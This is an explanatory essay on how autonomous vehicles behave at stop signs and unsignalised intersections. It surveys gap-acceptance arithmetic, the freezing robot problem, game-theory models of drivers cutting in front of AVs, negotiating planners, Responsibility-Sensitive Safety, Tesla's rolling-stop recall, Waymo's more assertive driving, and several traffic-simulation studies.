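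The best reply is that engineers can change buffers and acceleration limits. A year after the comfort study, Le Vine, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Automated cars*, simulated a queue of automated cars leaving a traffic light under a strict rule that each car keep far enough back to avoid hitting the one in front, whatever that car did next. With the most plausible settings, a ten-car queue cleared in 25% less time than a queue of human drivers. Using radio to start all the cars at the same moment saved relatively little extra time. The same lead researcher therefore found a large loss in one study and a large gain in the other, depending on how the simulated cars drove. Cars can follow a strict safe-distance rule and still clear a queue quickly, at least if every car in the queue is automated. According to the Department for Transport review, one slow human driver would reduce the benefit.

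It is harder to predict whether companies will choose the quicker settings. Passengers pay for the ride and benefit from its smoothness, while the drivers queuing behind bear much of the delay. In the interview with HERE, Le Vine described this as a conflict between private and public benefit. A city that wanted shorter queues might have to regulate for them. However, the Department for Transport review attributes about a quarter of UK congestion to crashes and other incidents, so AVs that slightly reduce the capacity of each junction could still reduce delay overall if they crash much less.

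### Waiting for a clear opening

A car's average wait grows much faster than the gap it needs. If priority vehicles arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the car at the front of the queue waits on average (exp(qt) − qt − 1)/q seconds for a gap of t seconds. With 1,200 priority vehicles an hour, the average wait is about 17 seconds for a 6.5-second gap, 48 seconds for a 9-second gap and 150 seconds for a 12-second gap.

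A car can get stuck for good if its software requires a certainty that other road users never provide, even though random traffic eventually produces a gap of any length. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied this problem in small robots moving through crowds of people. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the robot's planner, the software that chooses its path, rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a usable path typically exists. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

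The planner predicts each person's path separately and allows for error, so the area where each person might be grows the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, these areas soon overlap and cover every route. Several research groups have tried to solve this with better prediction.

Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate forecasts of each person's path would not be enough. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Trautman (2013) gives the example of people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Even with a perfect forecast of where each person would walk, the planner would find no path between them and would have to go round, although the people might willingly have made room. A planner with imperfect forecasts can't do better on average than one with perfect forecasts, so improving them wouldn't get the robot through.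 The planner fails because it doesn't allow for people changing course in response to the robot.

Press accounts of Google's early self-driving tests describe a similar standoff at a four-way stop. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely before it took its turn, but they kept edging forward, so it didn't move. Drivers often roll or creep forward at such stops, so a car that waits for them to follow the rules may wait a long time. It is unclear from one anecdote how often this happened, but the Department for Transport's 2016 review also noted evidence that four-way stops had been a challenge for AVs. Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. That service would hardly be practical if ordinary stop signs regularly stranded the cars, though the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was a much harder test.

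The standard way to prevent freezing is to predict how people will react to the robot. Trautman built a planner that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming that they will all make some room. He tested it in a Caltech dining hall at busy times, as part of a study with 488 runs. At close to one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one illustrated run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so excessive caution was itself a hazard. Later methods include *Frozone*, an algorithm that predicts where a robot is likely to freeze or obstruct people and steers it away from that zone.

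This answer suits all-way stops and uncontrolled intersections better than priority intersections. At an all-way stop, everyone is moving slowly, and an AV can edge forward, see whether the others hold back and stop again if they don't. At a priority intersection, a major-road driver who is 40 metres away, travelling at 13 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react has only about 20 metres left to stop, which requires hard braking at about 4 metres per second squared. The minor-road car must also yield by law. An AV that counted on cooperation would be gambling that the other driver was paying attention, so waiting may be the right decision even when it causes a long queue.

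### Losing a turn to people who know the car will yield

A car that moves off promptly when its turn comes may still lose that turn if other people know it will always give way. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at UC Santa Cruz, made this argument about pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to analyse who gives way at a crosswalk. The pedestrian chooses whether to cross or wait, and the driver chooses whether to yield or keep going.

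A pedestrian and a driver deciding who goes first are playing a version of the game of chicken, in which each would like the other to give way, but giving way is far better than colliding. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* explains that in most cities a "tiny risk of injury or death" is enough to make pedestrians cautious, which keeps traffic flowing. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, he explains that the pedestrian knows the self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) imagines the result in 2050, with Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked.

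The same game can describe a human driver and another vehicle that reach an intersection together. The payoffs below are in seconds lost, and the numbers are illustrative, not Millard-Ball's. A vehicle that lets the other cross first loses 4 seconds. If both wait, they hesitate for a second and are then equally likely to go first, so each loses 3 seconds on average. A crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds.

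| | Other vehicle waits | Other vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waits | Driver −3, other −3 | Driver −4, other 0 |
| Driver goes | Driver 0, other −4 | Driver −10,000, other −10,000 |

A driver who is sure that the other vehicle will wait should go, and one who is sure that it will go should wait. Otherwise, the choice depends on the risk. With these numbers, going first makes sense only if the chance that the other vehicle also goes is below about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. If human drivers fail to give way once in 100 such encounters and AVs once in 100,000, the average loss from going first would be 100 seconds against a human driver and a tenth of a second against an AV, compared with about 3 seconds from waiting. A selfish driver would therefore wait for human drivers and cut in front of AVs.

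When a human driver takes an AV's turn at an all-way stop, the number of vehicles that get through need not fall, because one car still crosses in that turn. The delay moves from the human driver to the AV and everyone queuing behind it, including other human drivers. Capacity falls if the AV stops abruptly or hesitates before trying again, because nobody uses that time. At a priority intersection, a driver who pulls out in front of an AV on the major road gets away sooner, but the AV and the traffic behind it have to brake. Drivers who make a habit of this could also cause collisions if they mistake an ordinary car for an AV and pull out in front of it.

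Exploiting an AV depends on recognising it and expecting it to yield. If drivers can't tell which cars are autonomous, they have to decide whether to cut in based on how the average car behaves. With the failure rates assumed above, AVs would then need to make up about 97% of traffic before cutting in was worthwhile. A car with a conspicuous sensor on its roof lacks this protection and could be exploited from its first day on the road. Companies could make their cars look more ordinary, but other road users may have good reasons for wanting to know which cars have no driver.

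Drivers also have less excuse than Millard-Ball's pedestrians. In much of the United States, a pedestrian on a crosswalk has the right of way, so a pedestrian who crosses in front of an AV is often claiming a right that human drivers fail to respect. A driver who takes someone else's turn at an all-way stop is breaking the law, and the AV's cameras can record it. The recordings might discourage some drivers if the police were willing to use them.

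Designers can do little to deter cutting in by making AVs less predictable. In this example, an AV would have to refuse to yield at least once in every 3,300 encounters to make cutting in not worthwhile, and no responsible company would cause crashes on purpose to deter other drivers. A company could instead make its cars set off promptly whenever their turn comes and the others have stopped, which is lawful and gives other drivers less time to cut in. Millard-Ball's model does not estimate how many drivers would try to exploit AVs, so experiments are needed to find out.

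### Stops that the driver behind does not expect

Strict obedience to the law could also cause collisions directly. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, and drivers behind them learn to expect this. An AV that stops fully, or starts to enter and then brakes for a cyclist, is driving legally, but the driver behind may be looking up the major road for a gap, assume the AV has gone, and run into it.

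Even at low speed, a short lapse in a driver's attention can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose an AV and the car behind it are rolling towards the line at 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, with 3 metres between them. The AV brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in just over a metre, which leaves the following car about 4.1 metres before contact. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car would travel 4.5 metres before starting to brake, so it hits the AV at full speed. An impact at 11 km/h would probably damage bumpers more than people, although it could injure someone's neck.

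The Department for Transport review reported in 2016 that, anecdotally, most accidents in driverless-car tests, including Google's, happened when another vehicle hit the test car from behind as it slowed down for safety. Atkins could not say how far engineers could tune this caution to match human driving. The law generally expects drivers to leave enough room to stop, so the following driver would usually be at fault. Pessimists reply that blame does not change the number of crashes, and that a car other drivers keep hitting is not safe for its passengers.

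Stopping is dangerous mainly when it surprises other drivers. Engineers can make an AV brake earlier and more gently, and wait until the way is clear before setting off, so that it rarely has to stop halfway. However, the longer wait that helps prevent collisions also makes the queue worse. Some sudden stops are also justified. An AV that brakes for a cyclist whom a human driver would not have seen risks a dented bumper but avoids a much more serious crash.

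The reports about Google's cars have another weakness as evidence, because drivers also run into the back of human-driven cars at intersections. A high share of such crashes among AVs could mean only that AVs cause few crashes of other kinds. Suppose that, over the same distance, a human-driven fleet had ten front-to-rear crashes and ten others, while an AV fleet had eight and two. The front-to-rear share would be 50% for the human-driven fleet and 80% for the AVs, even though the AVs had fewer crashes of both kinds. Only a comparison of crash rates in similar driving can show whether cautious stops make these collisions more frequent.

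## The case that autonomous vehicles must negotiate as human drivers do

At a busy four-way stop, a gap often appears only because one driver shows that they intend to go and another makes room. Some researchers therefore think that optimists and pessimists both focus too much on the length of gap an AV needs. They expect AVs to work well at these intersections if they can signal intent, edge forward and judge when others are yielding, and to cause trouble if they can't, however good their sensors are. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of planning methods, describes unsignalised intersections as places where drivers use movements such as creeping and hesitating to settle who goes and when.

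### Roadmanship, and how timid is too timid

*Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (Peng, Zhu and Lenneman, 2022), a paper from the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre Mcity, calls this skill roadmanship. The term comes from a 2018 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which defined it as driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to the hazards other people create, "regardless of legality". An AV that keeps braking hard for things that pose no real danger has poor roadmanship, because it creates a hazard for the driver behind. An AV that starts a turn into a safe gap and then aborts it also has poor roadmanship.

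Traffic law doesn't specify how many seconds' gap a driver must leave, so Peng and colleagues ask whether an AV should require at least two seconds or five before the next car arrives, and whether requiring ten is too timid. They propose measuring what human drivers do. If an AV's decisions are statistically indistinguishable from those of human drivers in the same situation, it should fit into local traffic. An AV would then count as too timid if it refused gaps that almost all drivers accept, and too bold if it took gaps that almost all drivers refuse.

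Peng and colleagues used a public traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to record more than 5,000 decisions by drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. They collected over 22,000 more at a roundabout. At the left turn, the distance to the oncoming car predicted drivers' choices better than the time until it arrived (89.8% accuracy against 83.3%). The researchers suggest that people struggle to judge the speed of a car coming straight at them because it only seems to grow larger. At the roundabout, where cars pass across the driver's view, time predicted choices as well as distance did.

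That finding weakens the case for having AVs copy people. A driver who accepts any gap over 60 metres has 4.6 seconds if the oncoming car is travelling at 13 metres per second, but only three seconds if it is travelling at 20. Designers have no reason to copy this mistake in an AV that measures speed accurately. The left-turn data also come from a single intersection with traffic lights, where Peng and colleagues found no noticeable effect of waiting time, unlike the American field research on critical gaps. Norms measured at one intersection may not apply at a stop sign elsewhere.

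### How a planner negotiates

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the behaviour of planners that simply avoid other vehicles as physically safe but "defensive and opaque". An extreme case of this behaviour is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot judges every path unsafe and stops moving.

A negotiating planner estimates how the other driver would respond to each movement the AV could make, then chooses the movement with the best expected result. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes one that reversed the car slightly at a four-way stop to get a human driver to go first. The planner chose this movement, which nobody had programmed, because it calculated that the other driver would probably respond by going.

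Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, simulated an AV and a human driver approaching an intersection where neither had priority. Their planner represents the future as a tree, with one branch in which the human crosses and another in which the human stops. It calculates the probability of crossing with a formula that other researchers fitted to the choices of 30 experienced drivers in a driving simulator:

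P(cross) = w/(1 + exp(−a·Tcross)) + (1 − w)/(1 + exp(−b·Tstop))

Tcross and Tstop measure how safely the human could still cross or stop, and w, a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both times depend on the AV's position and speed, so the AV can change the probability of the human yielding by changing its own speed. The planner also allows for a short delay before the AV can tell whether the human is crossing or stopping, and during that delay the AV's movement must suit either choice. When the researchers fixed the odds at 50/50, the AV slowed down. When they let the odds depend on the AV's motion, the planner estimated about an 86% chance that the human would yield, and the AV went ahead.

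The same calculation could lead an AV to drive aggressively, since approaching faster makes the other driver more likely to stop. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) shows the problem in a lane change, where a "selfish" planner merged into a small gap and forced the human to brake. Adding a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver made the AV leave more room. When turning left, the courteous version waited in the middle of the intersection until the oncoming driver had passed.

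Newer planners also make small movements to reveal what the other driver intends. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) starts with probabilities that the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It then makes a slight move and updates those probabilities based on the driver's response. Its test scenarios include an unsignalised four-way intersection. Creeping forward can help reveal the other driver's intentions as well as give the sensors a better view past an obstruction.

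### One encounter at a four-way stop

Suppose an AV stops first at a four-way stop. A human driver arrives on the cross street a second later and creeps forward at 0.5 metres per second without stopping. Each car is 3 metres from the other's path, so the human will reach the AV's path in six seconds.

An AV with a fixed threshold goes only if no moving car will reach its path within 6.1 seconds, the figure from the earlier example with a two-second buffer. It waits as a human driver creeps up. A second later, that driver's car is five seconds away, so the AV keeps waiting. The driver takes this as an invitation and goes. The AV has lost its turn, and will lose the next one too if another driver does the same.

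A negotiating AV might start by assuming a 50% chance that the human will yield. It accelerates gently for one second, moving half a metre and reaching 1 metre per second, and watches the other car. Suppose 80% of drivers who mean to yield would stop within that second, compared with 10% of those who mean to go. If the other car stops, the probability that its driver is yielding rises to 89%. The AV rolls on for another second at the same speed. If the other car is still stationary, and this second observation counts as much as the first, the probability reaches 98% and the AV commits to crossing. It has moved only 1.5 metres by then and could still stop more than a metre short of the other car's path. If the human had kept coming during the first second, the probability of yielding would have dropped to 18%, and the AV would have braked and let the other car through.

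The planner in *CogDrive* (2025) does something similar in an example from an urban intersection. Its AV approaches at 3.2 metres per second and slows slightly while it is unclear whether an oncoming car will yield. Once yielding looks likely, the AV accelerates gently and crosses.

Setting off promptly would also work in this encounter, since the AV stopped first and could still brake if the other driver kept coming. Negotiation is more useful when it is unclear who arrived first or when a driver ignores the order. Even then, a driver who has learned that the AV always backs down can keep creeping forward and go first, as in the game of chicken. The probabilities are invented, too, and a planner using the wrong ones could enter the intersection when it should wait.

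### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A company can let its cars negotiate and still set limits they must never cross. The best-known proposal for such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that it is impossible to guarantee a car will never be in a crash, because other drivers can hit it whatever it does. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

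RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + a·ρ)²/(2b) − vf²/(2B)

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at up to B, and the rear car accelerates at up to a until it responds, then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

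With both cars at 13 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and illustrative values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the safe distance is about 21 metres. A response time of 1.5 seconds raises it to 43 metres. If the rear car instead had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, which amounts to an infinite B, the 21 metres would become 31. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption, and want regulators to help choose reasonable values.

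At a junction, RSS lets a car without priority pull out if the approaching car can stop in time. The car pulling out is barely moving, so the last term in the formula is negligible. If the approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 54 metres, or 4.1 seconds. With a two-second response and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it is 78 metres, or six seconds. If AVs used these times as their critical gaps, a minor road facing 600 priority vehicles an hour would have a capacity of about 620 vehicles an hour with the shorter gap and 450 with the longer one.

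The RSS distance is only a minimum, as the 4.1-second gap shows. The AV in the earlier example needed the same 4.1 seconds to cross, so the approaching driver would probably have to brake. RSS might permit the manoeuvre, but a court could still find the approaching car an "immediate hazard" under California law.

The third rule means that priority never entitles a car to hit someone. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a driver with a green light who sees another car stuck in the intersection must brake if there is room. Likewise, an AV at a four-way stop must give up its turn if somebody else takes it. The rule prevents collisions but does nothing to stop drivers from exploiting AVs.

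*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) criticises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for not defining right of way or explaining when it passes from one vehicle to another. The paper argues that, without a clear rule, most people give way to whoever can occupy the space most quickly and easily. An AV can therefore use RSS to check when creeping forward is safe, but its planner still has to work out whose turn it is. The RSS safety proof also assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly (*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022), and this assumption fails when a driver runs a stop sign.

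### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, so the person behind the wheel remained responsible. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a car rolled through only if its owner had switched the feature on and it was approaching at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) with good visibility. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

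Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and used a software update to disable the feature that let them pass stop signs without stopping. The company knew of no crashes or injuries linked to it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). NHTSA (2022) said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

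The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla did not report how often cars used the feature and drivers could intervene. The case also provides little evidence about negotiation, because the software rolled through only when it detected nobody to negotiate with. The habit it copied from human drivers saves a second or two for the driver and does almost nothing for traffic at a busy intersection. The recall shows that American regulators will not accept such a habit just because it is common and the software applies it carefully.

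NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints about possible traffic violations by Tesla's system, including running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of cars failing to stop at stop signs, but argues that drivers in heavy city traffic need to be a little pushy to get anywhere.

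### Waymo's assertive turn

Waymo's change in driving style is a better test, because its cars have no driver and deal with other traffic all day. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that the cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. By late 2025, San Francisco residents were describing quicker and pushier cars. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

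Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop with several lanes that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers often do this, and it can let more vehicles through without adding a conflict, since two cars going straight side by side don't cross paths. But it departs from strict order of arrival, and a driver on the cross street who expects only one car to go could be surprised by the second.

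Some of the other reported behaviour is harder to defend as negotiation. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and a pedestrian said one accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo rolling through a stop, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents, but said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, which sometimes conflict. For example, a driver must not cross a double yellow line but must not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

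Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that imitating human drivers undermines the main argument for AVs, which is safety. Waymo maintains that assertive cars blend in better and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Neither side supports its argument by comparing delays or crashes before and after the change. The change is good evidence that a leading operator found excessive caution a practical problem, but it does not show whether the new style is as safe as the old one.

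### Human habits and the legal standard

AVs that learn from what people do may learn to break the law. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so an AV statistically indistinguishable from them would too. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers and others, partly answers this problem by grounding good driving in what road users expect of each other. This includes what people think drivers ought to do as well as what drivers usually do. People may expect the car in front to roll through a stop sign without thinking that it should.

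Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also requires AVs to be capable of driving legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June consultation containing its draft principles, treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

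The draft would require AVs to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly. Any human driving data used to judge their safety should represent sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers. So developers could still study how people negotiate, but could not cite rolling stops as evidence of good driving.

Excluding law-breakers from the data used to model AVs might make the AVs more cautious. Peng and colleagues found that drivers who crept towards the turn accepted shorter gaps than those who had stopped. If the same is true at stop signs, a sample of drivers who stop fully would include fewer who accept short gaps, and an AV modelled on it would wait for longer ones. One respondent to an earlier British consultation warned that AVs that seem too cautious could provoke people to drive aggressively.

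However, an AV can negotiate without breaking any rule by stopping completely, edging forward to test another driver's response, and then going promptly. It would break the law only by copying two common practices, rolling stops and going out of turn.

### Where the three positions part

| Point of dispute | AVs will do better than people | Strict rule-following will make things worse | AVs must negotiate |
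|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Better perception allows shorter gaps | Large buffers, full stops and lost turns cause queues | AVs keep traffic moving if they can quickly settle who goes |
| Human response | Drivers treat AVs much like other cars | Drivers exploit AVs or misread their stops | Drivers cooperate when an AV's intentions are clear |
| Collisions | Fewer, because AVs do not fail to look | More front-to-rear crashes and risky moves by impatient drivers | Fewer if AVs are predictable, but more if they misjudge who is yielding |
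| Unusual conditions | Constant attention and direct communication help | AVs get stuck when the usual rules or openings are missing | AVs cope if they can read what other drivers are doing |

The disagreement about how human drivers respond to AVs affects the other disagreements. If drivers treat AVs like any other car, engineers can settle much of the dispute about throughput by adjusting buffers and acceleration. But if they routinely take AVs' turns, shorter buffers will not be enough, and AVs will need a way to keep their turn without causing a crash.

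## What traffic simulations show about delay and conflicts

Traffic simulations let researchers change an AV's buffer or acceleration and measure the effect on other traffic. Most are microsimulations, which give each car its own rules for following the car ahead and entering gaps, and update every car's position a fraction of a second at a time. Researchers have mostly had to guess how AVs will drive, so the main difficulty is separating a simulation's findings from its designers' assumptions.

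### Identical cars where nobody has priority

Safarov and colleagues simulated about the simplest case possible, two ring roads that cross at a single point, with 30 identical AVs on each and no priority rule. They raised the density from 2 to 130 cars per kilometre by shortening each ring from 15 kilometres to about 230 metres, and simulated an hour of driving at each density they tried.

Away from the intersection, the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance from the car ahead. Each car aims for 13 metres per second (47 km/h) and stays about 1.6 seconds behind the one ahead. It enters the intersection only if it can pass through with two seconds to spare.

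For the two streams to alternate without anyone slowing down, cars on the same road must be about 67 metres apart, as in the earlier calculation. The general formula for this spacing, with l for a car's length, w for the road's width, v for the speed and t for the buffer, is:

s = 2(l + w) + 2·v·t

Both terms are doubled because a car from the other road has to cross in each space. The published density limit of 0.01492 vehicles per metre implies a speed of 12.6 metres per second and a flow of about 675 vehicles an hour on each road.

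With a one-second buffer, the cars could travel closer together, and the car-following model would slow them slightly. If stationary cars leave two metres between them, the two formulas give a speed of 11.7 metres per second, a spacing of 40 metres and a flow of about 1,050 vehicles an hour on each road. Both flows are calculated from the published settings, and Safarov and colleagues do not report them. Flow depends heavily on the buffer because, at the limit, buffers take up four of the 5.3 seconds between cars.

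### How one road can block the other

Below the density limit, cars from the two roads take turns and none has to slow down. This is partly because the simulation starts with one ring offset by half a space, so the two streams already fit together.

Between about 15 and 20 cars per kilometre, the pattern becomes irregular. One road dominates for a while, but its traffic is uneven enough for cars on the other road to get through occasionally. Above 20 cars per kilometre, traffic on one road flows without a break while cars on the other stand in a queue, which Safarov and colleagues call channel capture. Which road keeps flowing depends on small differences in how the cars start.

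The blocked cars never get a long enough gap because the flowing traffic is so evenly spaced. A stopped car needs a gap of about 5.3 seconds, which is 3.3 seconds to clear the crossing at the model's acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, plus the two-second buffer. At 20 cars per kilometre, a car passes roughly every 4.1 seconds, so every gap is too short. If the same 880 vehicles an hour arrived at random, about 27% of the gaps would last 5.3 seconds or more, and the queue would keep moving.

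A count of total traffic could miss capture entirely, because capture may not reduce the number of vehicles getting through per hour even though half the drivers are stuck. By the same car-following formula, one unobstructed road can carry about 1,400 vehicles an hour, slightly more than the 1,350 that both roads together carry by taking turns at the limit.

Real intersections differ from the simulated one in ways that mostly make capture less likely. Traffic arrives unevenly, drivers vary, and somebody usually lets a waiting car in. The model also has no turning vehicles, pedestrians or human drivers, and every car that crosses returns around the ring, so the traffic never eases.

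An ordinary all-way stop would prevent capture, because cars on the flowing road would have to stop and wait their turn. The simulated cars had no right-of-way law to obey, so the simulation is poor evidence against AVs that obey traffic law. It better supports the claim that cars can each behave safely and still produce a bad result together. Safarov and colleagues conclude that designing fixed rules that prevent collisions and also work well at every level of traffic is "extremely challenging". They suggest changing the cars' rules or adding a central controller for busy periods.

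### Automated cars at a yield sign

*Automated Vehicles With Communication Capabilities* (Georgiou, Portouli and Amditis, 2025) comes closer to ordinary streets by mixing AVs with human drivers at a priority intersection. The study used VISSIM, a commercial microsimulation program, to model major and minor roads with one lane in each direction and yield signs on the minor road. Traffic was 100 vehicles an hour on the minor links and 200, 400 or 600 on the major links. AVs made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the cars, and each scenario ran 20 times.

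An AV without communication slows to about 10 km/h just before the intersection, where its sensors can reliably detect crossing traffic. If the way is clear, it accelerates through. Otherwise it stops and waits until it can clear every conflicting path before the next vehicle arrives. An AV with communication receives information about approaching vehicles earlier, so it can sometimes continue without slowing.

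The table gives the average time all vehicles, including human-driven ones, took to travel one kilometre when going straight across from the minor road. At the 50 km/h speed limit, the trip takes 72 seconds without stopping.

| Major-road traffic (vehicles/h) | 10% AVs (s) | 30% AVs (s) | 50% AVs (s) | 50% AVs with communication (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 78 |
| 400 | 83 | 87 | 99 | 90 |
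| 600 | 104 | 165 | 322 | 269 |

On a quiet road, the extra AVs made almost no difference to delay. On the busiest road, they raised the average delay from about half a minute to more than four minutes. The results at 50% varied widely, with a standard deviation of 154 seconds, as expected when a queue is close to growing uncontrollably. All 18 scenarios included AVs, so the study measures the effect of adding more AVs rather than introducing the first ones.

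Communication cut the longest average time by 16%. With 30% AVs and the same heavy traffic, it made no significant difference on the minor road. Knowing early that the road is clear rarely helps when the road is busy, because most cars have to stop anyway.

The gap rule that Georgiou and colleagues describe is not cautious, so these delays are not proof that cautious AVs cause queues. From a standing start at their 2.5 metres per second squared, an AV needs about 3.5 seconds to cross the seven-metre road, allowing for a few metres between the stopping point and the first lane. The *Highway Capacity Manual* uses a gap of 6.5 seconds for human drivers. With 600 vehicles an hour from each direction on the major road and a follow-up time of four seconds, the capacity formula gives each minor approach about 190 vehicles an hour with the human gap and 510 with the AV's. More AVs should therefore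 have shortened the queue. The formula produces delays as long as the simulated ones only if the average driver needs a gap of around eight seconds.

A large safety buffer doesn't explain the delay on the minor road, so something else in the model must be causing it. An AV must wait until every conflicting path is clear at the same time, including those of vehicles coming from the opposite minor road. An AV waiting to turn left off the major road also blocks the vehicles behind it, because there is only one lane. The AVs' car-following rules may contribute too. The study is a warning that plausible rules can together cause severe delay at a busy intersection.

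### Four ways to drive within the law

CoEXist, a project funded by the European Union, tried to cover the range of ways in which AVs might drive. Olstam, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *An Approach for Handling Uncertainties Related to Behaviour and Vehicle Mixes*, describe its four "driving logics". They expect legal responsibility for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers, which would give companies a strong reason to avoid blame. All four logics therefore obey the road code strictly, and they differ mainly in how much room they leave:

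- **Rail-safe** vehicles follow a fixed path and brake for anything that could enter it. A shuttle with standing passengers would pass a pedestrian one metre from its path at less than 5 km/h. It can cross other traffic only where it has absolute right of way.
- **Cautious** vehicles aim never to be responsible for a crash. They stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead stops instantly, as though it had hit a brick wall.
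- **Normal** vehicles drive like an average person, but with faster reactions and none of the random variation.
- **All-knowing** vehicles predict everyone else perfectly, take short gaps and can force their way in without causing a crash. Olstam and colleagues do not expect anyone to build one in the foreseeable future.

A cautious AV turning across traffic must not make an approaching driver slow down, and it must leave that driver enough room to stop if the AV breaks down halfway across. In the earlier example of a car crossing an eight-metre road, the AV takes 4.1 seconds to clear the road. An approaching car at 13 metres per second, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop, or 3.1 seconds at its initial speed. The AV therefore needs a gap of 7.2 seconds, only 0.7 seconds more than the manual's figure for human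 drivers. The longer gap would reduce the minor road's capacity by 11% with 600 priority vehicles an hour and by 21% with 1,200.

The project's published test of the driving logics used four road layouts in VISSIM, and the only junction among them was a one-lane approach to a traffic light. Fewer vehicles got through as cautious AVs replaced human drivers, while more got through when the replacements were normal or all-knowing AVs. The normal AVs kept gaps similar to those of human drivers, and Olstam and colleagues attribute the gain to their more consistent driving. Results from a traffic light apply only indirectly to a stop sign, but all these AVs obeyed the law strictly, and whether traffic improved or worsened still depended on how they drove within it.

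The settings rest on little evidence. CoEXist ran three automated prototypes on a test track at Helmond in the Netherlands and recorded how they followed one another. Sukennik (2020), in *Micro-simulation guide for automated vehicles*, says that the data cover only following, and that several other settings are assumptions that users should change if they disagree. VISSIM's maker, PTV Group, includes three of the logics in the program as ready-made behaviours, with these assumptions built in, and calls the all-knowing one "aggressive".

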